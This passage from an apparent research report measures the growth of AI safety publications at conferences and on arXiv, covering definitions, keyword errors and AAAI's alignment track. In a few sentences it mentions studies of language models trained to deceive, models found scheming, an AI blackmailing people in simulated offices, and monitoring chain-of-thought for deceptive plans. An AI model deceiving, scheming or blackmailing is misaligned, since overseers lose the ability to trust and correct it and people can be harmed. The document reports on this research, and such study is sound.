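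| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 1.6 | 2.4 |

After the inflection that Silva places between 2023 and 2024, the growth factor fell sharply, but the yearly gain barely changed. The difference between 2.5 and 2.4 points is well within the sampling error of about 0.4. Repeating the 2024 gain would have given a share of 6.5% for 2025, almost exactly the actual figure.

This agrees with the tracker of the three largest conferences but does not independently confirm it. About 59% of the papers in Silva's dataset come from those conferences, both projects used DeepSeek models, and their four classes are nearly identical. The series also ends too early to be a good test of whether reasoning models had an effect. Because of submission deadlines, 2026 is the first year in which a reaction should be easy to see. Silva collected papers from 2026 but excluded them because several conferences had not yet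 published their proceedings.

Some of the growth may also come from the definition. Silva's rules count research on adversarial robustness as safety if the target is a large language model, but as reliability if it is a narrow vision model. Someone who spent 2021 attacking image classifiers and 2024 jailbreaking chatbots would count as a new safety researcher, even though the work had changed little. Many machine learning researchers switched to language models in those years.

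The counts do not show how common such cases were, but there may have been many. Work on attacking, constraining and testing models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Safety's share of accepted papers grew by 5.9 percentage points over the period, and this work accounts for about 3.7 of them. The rule for robustness matters less for research into how models work, which also grew, from about 0.3% to 2.1% of accepted papers. The rule therefore does not explain all of the growth, though the jump in 2024 may overstate how many people changed their interests.

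### Why broader counts look flatter

Under a broad definition that also includes fairness and privacy, growth did not accelerate in 2024. The AI Index's count of responsible AI papers at six conferences had its fastest recent growth in 2023, at 43%. The count rose by 28.8% in 2024, from 992 to 1,278, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), which describes this as "continuing a steady annual rise since 2019". Growth slowed to 19% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026).

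These are raw counts, and the conferences were growing too. Silva's totals for the same six conferences make it possible to estimate shares:

| Year | Responsible AI papers | Share | "Security and safety" papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 489 | 9.0% | 168 | 3.1% |
| 2021 | 644 | 10.3% | 215 | 3.4% |
| 2022 | 696 | 10.5% | 285 | 4.3% |
| 2023 | 992 | 11.6% | 276 | 3.2% |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 10.9% | 521 | 4.4% |
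| 2025 | 1,521 | 9.5% | 641 | 4.0% |

The estimates are rough, since the two projects may not include exactly the same papers. But applying Stanford HAI's percentages for each conference to Silva's totals gives results within 3% of the 2024 and 2025 counts.

On these figures, responsible AI lost ground in 2024, the year in which narrowly defined safety grew fastest. Part of the reason is arithmetic. The growth factor of a broad category is an average of its parts' factors, weighted by their size in the earlier year. If safety makes up a fraction $w$ of the category, then

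$$F_{\text{broad}} = w F_{\text{safety}} + (1 - w) F_{\text{rest}}.$$

Counting ethics papers together with safety papers hides most of the jump in safety between 2023 and 2024, because ethics is the larger group and grew more slowly. In Silva's data, ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout. If it was exactly 6% in both years, the combined share would have risen from 7.5% to 10.0%, a factor of only 1.3, while safety alone grew by a factor of 2.7.

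Including other topics in the definition lowers the growth factor but not the gain, which would still be 2.5 points in this example. The gain disappears only if the other topics' share of papers shrinks, and in the AI Index some of them did lose share. Between 2023 and 2024, papers on transparency and explainability fell from 393 to 355 and those on privacy from 213 to 186, while the conferences grew by more than a third. Fairness papers nearly doubled, from 212 to 408, which offset part of the loss in share. A broad count also misses shifts between topics, because a researcher who moves from explainability to safety leaves the responsible AI total unchanged.

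Even the AI Index's narrower category looks different from Silva's safety class. Its number of security and safety papers almost doubled in 2024, but their share was only slightly above its 2022 level. In 2025 the number of papers grew by 23%, but their share fell because the conferences grew by 36%. Taken literally, the fall in share would mean that interest in safety cooled just after reasoning models appeared.

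I would not take the AI Index's figures literally, because it finds papers by keyword. Silva avoided keywords because "alignment" can refer to matching up images and "bias" can be a statistical term. A fixed list can also miss new vocabulary. The shares for individual conferences vary implausibly. According to Stanford HAI, responsible AI fell from 13.8% to 9.0% of papers at NeurIPS in 2024 but rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML, a very similar conference. The 2026 edition describes the share at general conferences as flat since 2019, but it also reports a fall from about 13% to 8% in one year at AAAI, another general AI conference.

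Keyword searches can wrongly count many unrelated papers as safety research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested their own list of 114 safety terms on papers they had labelled by hand. The list caught 91% of the safety papers but also flagged 41% of the unrelated ones, so they added a language model as a second filter.

Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety remained broad. Silva compared their classification with a separate one, paper by paper. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller counted as safety, Silva's first stage put only 27% in the safety class. It put 31% in reliability and 32% in general machine learning, often because a word such as "safe" had a different technical meaning. The two classifications agreed on 81% of ethics papers. Researchers in this area seem to agree fairly well on what AI ethics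 is, but much less on what AI safety is.

The broadest count is the Research Almanac from ETO, which trained a classifier on a "very broad definition" covering anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. ETO found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research, with an especially big jump in 2023. In its newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, ETO credits the United States with 11,829 articles, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. American output grew by 66% over those five years, or about 11% a year, while China's grew by 365% and India's by 1,481%.

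The narrow and broad counts show very different rates of growth, but ETO's data end too early to show whether reasoning models brought a new spurt or growth stayed steady. The data stop in December 2024, about three months after OpenAI released o1-preview. The 2023 jump supports the view that growth sped up before reasoning models.

### Where the authors come from

The growth in safety papers probably did not come from ethics researchers starting to call their work safety, which would have raised the count without any new interest in reducing harm from AI. In Silva's data, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, roughly as fast as the conferences grew, so ethics does not appear to have lost many researchers to safety.

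Safety and ethics also have largely separate authors. Roytburg and Miller applied their filters to twelve conferences and kept 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 2020 to 2025, excluding ICML and NeurIPS 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, about 83% of collaborations were between people in the same field. A chain of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the field labels had been random.

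Roytburg and Miller call this a schism, which somewhat overstates their results. Two ethics researchers were connected within five steps only 15.0% of the time, less often than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller also describe brokerage between the fields as highly concentrated, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between them. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels, so most of that concentration is a feature of the co-author network as a whole. Their labels are also crude, since about half of the authors in the network had used terms from both lists. Researchers still clearly prefer to work within their own field, which makes large-scale conversion from ethics to safety less likely.

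Companies could also have produced the growth, in which case it would be weak evidence about universities. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five leading AI companies with six American universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They began with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used keywords and language models to pick out research on safety and reliability. Their definition covers models from training to public use and includes bias and privacy.

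The universities produced 795 such papers and the companies 383. Dividing the credit for each paper among its authors reduces these figures to 438 and 255. By that measure, safety and reliability made up 12% of the universities' generative AI papers and 16% of the companies'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the six universities.

In ETO's newer, worldwide ranking, seven of the ten most productive organisations are universities. Carnegie Mellon now leads with 646 articles, about twice as many as Microsoft.

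Academics write a large part of safety research under any of these definitions, although the most cited work comes from companies. Neither source can show whether universities reacted to reasoning models. Strauss and colleagues stopped collecting papers two months after DeepSeek released R1. They noted that companies had published very little on the safety of agents by then.

### Should safety include present harms?

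Silva adopted the narrow definition to criticise it. Silva starts from the companies' safety frameworks, which specify which dangers require a company to act. These concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most contain no threshold for discrimination (NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions). The frameworks influence which tests people build, and the tests influence which research gets funded and published. A definition that began as company policy can therefore determine which harms count as catastrophes and which as mere bias. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, Silva argues that the "humanity" this research is meant to protect excludes Black people in particular.

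Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva acknowledges that this is partly a result of the definition, because the rules normally assign social bias in language models to ethics and so exclude most bias papers from the safety class.

Other evidence for the objection depends less on the labels. Researchers have found in several papers that toxicity filters, efforts to make models less offensive and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. They framed this as an ethical problem, but a safety method that hurts some of a system's users is surely flawed as a safety method. I find this the most convincing part of the case, and it would justify a wider definition even for someone who cares mainly about catastrophes.

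People usually defend the narrow definition by arguing that some risks are far worse than others. Silva quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2023 that digital intelligence replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva replies that what counts as catastrophic depends on who is judging. Most of the field's conference papers also address catastrophic risks only indirectly, even though the severity of those risks is the argument for a separate field. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%, are about control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations or biorisk.

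A more practical defence is that a broad definition includes too much. Almost any improvement makes a model more reliable, so if reliability counts as safety, a laboratory can present ordinary product development as safety research. Critics call this "safetywashing". Silva kept reliability in a separate class partly for this reason.

Critics of the narrow agenda also argue that focusing on speculative dangers diverts money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument and contrast it with the complaint that ethicists' demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for engineers to act on. Publication counts give the distraction argument only limited support. Ethics kept its overall share of papers while safety grew, although the share for ethics at the machine learning and language conferences had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, compared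 with 6.4% for safety. But paper counts are a poor measure of public attention or political influence, which are much of the critics' concern.

Widening the definition would not by itself reveal much work on present harms. Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers in their study for high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found these subjects in only 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. One reason may be that companies rarely share data on how people use their systems.

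Some researchers want AI ethics and AI safety to cooperate without merging. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers with risks from future capabilities, but concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance were common to both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two fields work together on these shared problems and argue openly about the rest, rather than attacking or ignoring each other or dividing the conference programme between them.

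For the ethics collection, they used the complete proceedings of two specialist conferences founded in 2018. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety, so for the safety collection they extended an earlier one with papers from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. This method is reasonable for comparing ideas but would measure growth poorly, because it can miss newcomers at universities whom nobody yet associates with safety.

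The narrow definition is better for judging whether reasoning models set off a spurt. Those models mainly raised new worries about misuse, deception and loss of control, and a total that also includes fairness and privacy could hide a reaction to them. Using the narrow definition here does not assume that present harms matter less. Silva counts ethics and reliability separately, so a reader who prefers a broader definition can add them back.

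## Safety preprints on arXiv and the turn to reasoning models and agents

Preprints are better than conference papers for detecting a quick reaction to new models, because researchers can post them as soon as they finish. If o1-preview or DeepSeek-R1 set off a spurt, the number of safety preprints on arXiv should be unusually high in 2025. The best available count does not show this, though it stops at the end of 2025 and several things distort it.

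### Counts up to 2025

The count comes from *A genealogy of AI safety*, which used one combined arXiv search for a set of safety-specific phrases. A paper that matches any of the phrases counts once, in the year its authors submitted it. The table compares this count with Maganur and Kejriwal's totals for cs.AI, arXiv's artificial intelligence category.

| Year | Safety preprints | cs.AI preprints | Ratio | Growth factor of the ratio | Yearly gain (points) |
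|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 12,520 | 2.8% | – | – |
| 2022 | 427 | 14,805 | 2.9% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2023 | 890 | 21,847 | 4.1% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 33,061 | 6.6% | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 44,832 | 8.5% | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The ratio removes most of the general growth in AI papers, but it is not a true share, since authors can file a safety paper under machine learning or language processing without listing it in cs.AI. Safety preprints increased by 146% in 2024, while cs.AI grew by 51%. In 2025 the increases were 74% and 36%, so safety was still growing faster than AI research overall, but by a smaller margin.

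The gains of 2.6 and 1.9 points equal those at the three largest conferences in the same years. Their equal size is a coincidence, since a different denominator would change it. The similar pattern is still useful evidence, because one project used search phrases and the other a language model, and arXiv hosts many papers that those conferences would reject. However, the two series overlap, because many preprints later become conference papers.

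The ratio reached 8.5% in 2025, the same level it would have reached by repeating its average gain from 2023 and 2024. Repeating the 2024 gain would have brought it to 9.2% and required about 300 more safety preprints than the search found. Repeating the 2024 growth factor would have required about 1,000 more than the search found. The gain fell from 2.6 points in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025, a drop of about two standard errors if only sampling error is counted, but there are certainly other sources of error.

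Yearly totals cannot show in which month growth sped up, and nobody seems to have published monthly counts. The average was 74 safety preprints a month in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 318 in 2025. The 2025 average would be the same whether output climbed evenly through the year or jumped to 318 in January and stayed there. A speed-up in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, would also be hard to see. Any preprints posted in response during the last 110 days of the year count towards 2024, which makes the 2025 gain look smaller, though few groups could have responded that quickly.

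### arXiv's own break

arXiv as a whole began to grow much faster at about the time reasoning models appeared. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog. That is growth of about 10% a year for eight years, followed by 40% a year for two. A raw count of preprints on almost any popular subject would therefore seem to take off after o1-preview.

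Growth in cs.AI is less certain. 闻乐 (2026), a writer for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions to the category grew more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026, while arXiv's other categories roughly doubled. Maganur and Kejriwal found growth of only 36% in 2025, so for both figures to be right, cs.AI submissions would have had to more than quadruple in 2026.

The totals are also inconsistent. Maganur and Kejriwal counted an average of 2,755 papers a month in 2024. Six times that is over 16,500, which would leave the other categories with growth of about a third. arXiv's figure probably covers a narrower group, such as papers with cs.AI as their main category. It also includes submissions that moderators later reject.

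There is no reliable count of safety preprints for 2026, and the uncertainty about cs.AI would make one hard to interpret. Safety preprints would have to reach about 4,300 in 2026 to keep pace with the growth of arXiv as a whole since 2024, or about 13,000 to keep pace with a sixfold rise in cs.AI. If the total were 6,000, safety preprints would have grown much faster than arXiv as a whole but much more slowly than cs.AI.

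The denominator matters for earlier years too. The 2,191 safety preprints of 2024 equal 6.6% of Maganur and Kejriwal's cs.AI papers, but only 3.5% of the 62,520 AI papers that Stanford HAI found in repositories such as arXiv that year, and 0.8% of its total of about 258,000 AI publications. That total grew by just 6.3% in 2024, so safety preprints grew by a factor of 2.3 relative to it, compared with 1.6 relative to cs.AI. The jump in 2024 is visible with either denominator. Stanford HAI's series ends that year, so it can't show how safety's share changed afterwards.

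### Errors in the search

Searching for general words finds many papers that have little to do with safety. In November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align" (*AI Safety for Everyone*, 2025). After adding 117 papers found through citations, they had 2,783 candidates and kept 383, about one in seven. Some of the rest were relevant to safety but too specific to one application.

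*A genealogy of AI safety* had the same problem. Its first search for interpretability papers included the word "interpretability" on its own, which caught almost all of general machine learning, and removing it cut the count severalfold. Even phrases such as "AI control" and "value learning" match unrelated papers. "Alignment" can mean matching up images, keeping a system's goals in line with people's intentions, or tuning a chatbot to users' preferences.

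As with Silva's labels, a constant error would do little harm to the yearly gain. Suppose that the search finds a fraction $r$ of the real safety papers and also wrongly picks up a fraction $f$ of all AI papers. If $s_t$ is the true ratio of safety papers to AI papers, the measured ratio is

$$\hat{s}_t = r s_t + f.$$

When $r$ and $f$ stay fixed, $f$ cancels out of the gain, and $r$ shrinks every gain by the same proportion.

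The errors probably did change, however. After ChatGPT, many more authors used "alignment" for routine chatbot tuning, which may have raised $f$ in 2023 and 2024. By 2025 safety researchers were using new terms, such as "scheming" and "monitorability", and a search without them would have a lower $r$. Both changes would exaggerate the growth in 2024 and hide some of it in 2025. If the search missed 8% of the relevant papers in 2025, that would be enough to explain why the gain was smaller than in 2024. It would need to have missed about a fifth to explain the lower growth factor.

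Double counting is a smaller problem, because the combined search counts each paper once even if it matches several phrases or appears in several arXiv categories. Adding up separate searches for each topic would overstate the total many times over. Cross-listing still affects the choice of denominator. *The Pulse of AI Research*, an anonymous analysis of arXiv data, covers about 106,000 papers in cs.AI and three related categories from January 2025 to March 2026. That is roughly 7,100 a month, nearly twice the 2025 average for cs.AI alone. Measured against this wider set of papers, safety would be about 4.5% of AI preprints in 2025.

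A citation-based method gives a total only about half as large. *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* describes a database that began with about 350 known safety papers. Its creator collected some 8,000 papers that cite at least three of them and kept those that Claude classified with high confidence as being about safety. The database now has close to 4,000 papers, while the keyword search found 7,672 from 2021 to 2025 alone. The citation method favours work related to the original 350 papers and misses papers by newcomers who cite other literature, so it would be a poor way to detect an influx from outside the field. The total is also not broken down by year.

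### AI-written papers and new rules

AI tools also make papers quicker to write, and Boboris says they are helping to drive the rise in submissions. This complicates the spurt hypothesis more than the other distortions do, because the tools improved at the same time as the systems that safety researchers study. Reasoning models and agents could have increased the number of safety preprints simply by helping people write them.

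Comparing safety with all AI papers corrects for this only if the tools speed up every kind of AI research equally. They may speed up safety research more, which would raise safety's share of papers without any new interest in safety. For example, an agent can run a thousand attacks on a chatbot overnight, but it can't run experiments with a physical robot that quickly.

arXiv's attempts to control the flood have the opposite effect on the count:

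- October 2025: the computer science section stops considering surveys and position papers unless they have already passed peer review, according to *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice on arXiv's blog. The technology news site 404 Media reports that arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of old rules.
- July 2026: arXiv makes clear that authors risk a year's suspension for submitting unchecked AI output, such as citations to papers that do not exist. CERN Courier (2026) reports that rejection rates have risen and that the number of submissions held for review has risen faster still.
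- October 2026: arXiv limits every submitter to two submissions a month, including rejected ones.

The first of these rules probably matters most for safety, which produces many surveys and position papers. But it came too late to affect the 2025 total much. If one safety preprint in five was a survey or position paper, and all of them disappeared in November and December, the year's count would fall by about 3%. The effect on 2026 could be much larger.

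The new cap has not reduced submissions so far. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap lets moderators' spare time determine how much science enters the record. If the cap starts to reduce submissions, the number of preprints will partly depend on how many papers arXiv's volunteers can check, making it a worse guide to how much research people are doing.

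### Did the subject matter change?

Safety researchers could have turned to reasoning models and agents without the field growing any faster. AI research as a whole moved that way, which gives a baseline for safety papers. *The Pulse of AI Research* sorted its papers into 20 topics by the words in their abstracts. Between January 2025 and March 2026, the share about agents rose from 4.2% to 7.9%, and the share about reasoning from 2.2% to 4.3%. The share about language models in general fell from 8.9% to 7.2%, which the analysis attributes to those papers moving into more specific subfields. If safety researchers merely followed the rest of the field, the share of safety papers about agents would have roughly doubled too.

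The largest earlier change in subject came with chatbots. Silva found that research into how models work fell from 56% of accepted safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, as work on attacking and constraining models overtook it. Agent foundations, which studies the mathematics of idealised agents and has little to do with current AI agents, fell from 18% to under 1%, although the number of papers went from six to about eight.

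*A genealogy of AI safety* also searched arXiv for individual topics. These are the yearly growth factors for its two best-documented ones:

| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Preprints in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 657 |
| RLHF and related methods | 6.4 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1,777 |
| Combined safety search | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3,813 |
| All cs.AI papers | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 44,832 |

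Interpretability preprints did grow faster after reasoning models appeared, even relative to cs.AI, which is the best sign of a spurt in the arXiv data. DeepSeek-R1's open weights may have contributed. Another plausible cause is sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts, which are among the search terms. Anthropic published a prominent study using them in May 2024, and Google DeepMind released a free collection of them that July. Both came before o1-preview, and they gave academics a ready-made method to apply.

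Companies and nonprofits did most of the prominent early work on the new dangers. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, a study of models deliberately trained to deceive, appeared in January 2024, eight months before o1-preview. In December 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research reported scheming in five of the six leading models it tested. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, published a study of how to control agents in April 2025, and Anthropic's study of blackmail in simulated offices followed in June.

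Reading a model's written reasoning for warning signs followed a similar course. A reasoning model that plans to deceive its users may reveal this in its chain of thought, so a person or a second model could check the text before the first model acts. The check works only if the text reflects the process that produces the answer, a property called faithfulness. In July 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute backed a joint position paper on keeping such checks possible. *A genealogy of AI safety* gives faithfulness its own arXiv count but finds no itemised grants for it, so academics who studied it probably relied on general funding.

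This list may leave out early university papers, because its recent milestones come from a review of the field and from companies' own publications. According to Stanford HAI, academia produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and industry produced 11%, excluding papers with unknown affiliations. The shares could be quite different for papers on reasoning-model safety and agent safety, and there seems to be no yearly count of either group by affiliation.

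Older lines of research also began to cover agents. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and engineers have long written such cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from Australia's national science agency and the University of Ottawa, adapts the method to generative and agentic AI. Traditional safety cases depend on engineers specifying what a system can do before they build it, but developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training, and the supplier may change the model without telling its users.

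Lee and colleagues found that papers on AI safety cases became much more common from 2024, so the topic was growing before agents were very useful. Only 35 of the 112 papers in their review are arXiv preprints, so a count limited to arXiv misses most of the work in subfields like this one.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to a published paper

RealSafe-R1, the safety-trained version of DeepSeek-R1, illustrates the delay between a model and the research on it. The last two rows show the earliest of the three big conferences its team could have submitted to.

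| Step | Date | Days after the release of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek releases R1 | January 20, 2025 | 0 |
| ICML 2025 deadline | January 30, 2025 | 10 |
| RealSafe-R1 preprint | April 2025 | 71 to 100 |
| NeurIPS 2025 deadline | May 15, 2025 | 115 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | December 2025 | at least 315 |

The preprint appeared about three months after R1's release, and a NeurIPS presentation would have come more than ten months after. A university group that needed one extra month would have missed the NeurIPS deadline and had to wait for ICLR 2026, when R1 was more than a year old. The creator of the Claude-read database complains that academics often treat year-old models as cutting edge, and this timetable partly explains why.

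### New topics or new people?

A wave of papers on agent safety could come from safety researchers who have dropped older subjects, from other AI researchers who are new to safety, or from the same people writing more. Only the second would be an influx. The number of papers is

$$n_t = a_t \times p_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the number of active authors and $p_t$ the average number of papers per author, with credit for each paper divided among its authors. Boboris reports a sharp rise in submissions per author across open repositories. If $p_t$ rose by 20% among safety researchers in 2025, then growth of 74% in papers would mean only 45% more authors.

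A growing share of safety papers at the three largest conferences comes from outside the established safety community, which suggests that new researchers are entering the field. But some of these researchers may have worked on safety for years, and the conference tracker doesn't record when each author began.

Authors' publication histories would largely settle whether reasoning models drew new people into safety research. For every paper on reasoning-model or agent safety, one could check each author's papers from the previous three years and sort the authors into safety researchers, other AI researchers and people with no earlier papers. The last group would be mostly new students, and their supervisors' publications would show whether the laboratory was also new to safety. If reasoning models drew people in, then from early 2025 the number of first-time safety authors should exceed its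 earlier trend, and many of them should start with work on reasoning models or agents.

A large number of safety papers about agents by first-time authors would not prove that agents drew those authors to safety research. Suppose a field publishes 100 safety papers one year and 150 the next, including 40 about agents by first-time authors. If the earlier trend predicted 150, those authors would probably have come anyway and written about chatbots. If it predicted 110, agents may well have attracted them. Their first papers look the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart still requires good monthly counts of safety papers from before o1-preview.

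Someone could now produce monthly counts of safety papers and newcomers to the field fairly cheaply. *The Guardrail*, a free website, collects new arXiv papers every day and uses a language model to identify and tag those relevant to safety. The counts would come from running the same classifier on every AI preprint since 2022 and matching the results to author records. This would also avoid the main weakness of the keyword search, because a language model can recognise a paper on scheming even if that word is not on the keyword list.

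## Conference tracks and workshops for safety research

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the largest general AI conferences, created a special track on AI alignment before OpenAI released o1-preview. The track has its own reviewers, sessions and pages in the proceedings. Its second edition, the first that could include reactions to reasoning models, published 61% more papers than the previous one. But the whole conference grew too, so the track's share of accepted papers rose only from about 2.2% to 2.5%, and the papers' subjects changed more than that share did.

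### What organisers commit to

A topic can have four kinds of place at a conference, and they cost the organisers very different amounts of effort:

- A workshop takes up a room for a day or two. The organisers pick it from that year's proposals, and the people who proposed it find the speakers and reviewers. Nobody promises it a place the following year.
- A subject area is an entry on the submission form, which helps the organisers send each paper to reviewers who know the topic. It costs almost nothing to add, and the paper still competes under the general criteria.
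- A special track has its own chairs and criteria, and usually its own sessions. The organisers have to recruit experts for it every year and set aside part of the programme.
- A separate conference needs its own venue, money, reviewers and audience, with no host to rely on.

Topics don't always go through these stages in order. In 2023, AAAI had both a new special track on safe and robust AI and SafeAI, a safety workshop then in its fifth edition. Workshops can also move between conferences. AIGOV, which covers AI governance, alignment, morality and law, ran at IJCAI, another general AI conference, in 2024 and at AAAI in 2025.

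The alignment track is a much bigger commitment. AAAI's *AIA track oral talks 1* (2025) lists fifty talks from the track, in ten one-hour sessions over four days. The track also has its own volume of the proceedings, which ran to 586 pages in its first year (AAAI, 2025).

Reviewers also apply separate criteria, judging whether a paper addresses a central problem of alignment and whether it engages with earlier work in that field. The second criterion favours people who already know the literature, so a newcomer from computer vision might find the main track easier. Researchers have to choose a track in advance because AAAI does not transfer papers between the two.

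### How the alignment track began

The track goes back to before ChatGPT. Jasour (2022), in *AAAI-23 Special Track on Safe and Robust AI*, announced its earliest predecessor on a mailing list on July 13, 2022, four and a half months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AAAI has changed the track's name twice since then:

| Conference | Track | Papers due | Subject keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-23 | Safe and Robust AI | summer 2022 | 14 |
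| AAAI-24 | Safe, Robust and Responsible AI | August 15, 2023 | 18 |
| AAAI-25 | AI Alignment | August 15, 2024 | 12 |
| AAAI-26 | AI Alignment | August 1, 2025 | 12 |
| AAAI-27 | AI Alignment | August 21, 2026 | 22 |

The original track was mostly about engineering reliable systems, and none of the topics in AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* concerns language models. The topics include safe control, detecting anomalies, measuring uncertainty, and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system will behave as specified.

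In 2023 AAAI kept all of these topics and added explainability, fairness, and the problems of generative AI, such as hallucination and prompt injection (hiding instructions to a model in text it reads). AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI* refers to a "recent explosion of interest in generative AI systems", so this change was almost certainly a reaction to ChatGPT and similar products.

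AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* went further, replacing the engineering list with eight topics, including aligning systems with human values, supervising increasingly capable systems, governance and superintelligence. AAAI said it aimed to put these problems "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". The new track seems to have directly replaced the old one, since the rule limiting submissions per author still contains the old track's abbreviation.

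AAAI opened submissions for that conference on July 8, 2024, and papers were due on August 15, four weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview. Authors had to select the alignment track when they submitted, so it must have existed by then, and reasoning models cannot have prompted AAAI to create it. ChatGPT or GPT-4 could have, since they came out about 19 and 16 months before submissions opened.

Researchers from universities and industry created the track together. Of its first five chairs, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Lindsay Sanneman were at MIT, Yoshua Bengio was at Mila, and Cem Anil and Joe Benton were at Anthropic. Since the second edition, all the chairs have been academics. Hadfield-Menell has chaired every edition, so the track has never run without one of its founders. Continuing without them would be a good test of whether AAAI has institutionalized it.

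The track may at first have shrunk because of its new name. The printed proceedings of the 2024 track fill two parts, according to AAAI (2024), while those of the first alignment track fit in a single volume. A count of papers in "AAAI's safety track" would therefore probably fall from 2024 to 2025, but only because AAAI had narrowed the subject.

### Before and after reasoning models

The first two AAAI alignment tracks make a convenient comparison because papers for AAAI-25 were due before the release of o1-preview, and papers for AAAI-26 were due more than ten months after it. The AAAI-26 deadline also came about six months after DeepSeek released R1.

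The contents pages of the two volumes list 66 papers (AAAI, 2025) and 106 papers (AAAI, 2026). The conference's submission totals below come from AAAI (2026). Its accepted-paper totals come from Paper Copilot's *AAAI 2025 Venue Overview* and from *Two IML contributions to AAAI 2026* (2026), a news item from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI).

| | AAAI-25 | AAAI-26 | Growth |
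|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the whole conference | 15,532 | 30,948 | 99% |
| Accepted papers | 3,032 | 4,167 | 37% |
| Papers in the alignment track | 66 | 106 | 61% |
| Track papers as a percentage of accepted papers | 2.2% | 2.5% | 0.4 points |

The gain of 0.4 points is about the same size as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The conference's acceptance rate fell from about 23% to 18%, so the number of accepted papers understates how much interest grew, but this applies to other subjects as well as alignment.

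Even a real gain of this size would be too small to call a spurt. Safety's share of papers at the three largest machine learning conferences grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 a year in 2025 and 2026. At that rate, the alignment track would have reached at least 3% of AAAI's accepted papers. The track also had the advantage of being new, since some researchers who sent safety papers to the main track in 2024 may have overlooked it and switched a year later.

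However, AAAI-26 was unusual, which makes it a poor basis for comparison. It was the first AAAI conference held in Asia. About 20,000 of the nearly 29,000 main-track submissions came from China, according to AAAI (2026), and computer vision was one of the three largest subjects. A large increase in vision papers would lower alignment's share even if interest in alignment hadn't fallen. The track also had only one edition before o1-preview, so it has no earlier trend to compare against.

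Submissions to the track would be better evidence of interest than acceptances, but AAAI's totals do not list them separately. Paper numbers in the schedule of talks run up to 752. If AAAI numbered the submissions in order, the track received at least 752, or 2.4% of the conference total, and accepted at most 14% of them. That looks stricter than the main track, but AAAI removed about a fifth of main-track submissions before review for breaking its rules. If the alignment track lost a similar fraction, about 600 papers remained and the acceptance rate was 18%, the same as for the conference as a whole.

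### The subjects changed

Titles are a crude guide to what papers are about, but more of them mention reasoning or agents in the AAAI-26 volume than in the AAAI-25 one. The words "reasoning", "chain-of-thought" or any form of "agent", including "agentic" and "multi-agent", appear in 5 of the 66 titles from AAAI-25 (8%) and 20 of the 106 from AAAI-26 (19%). The difference is about two standard errors.

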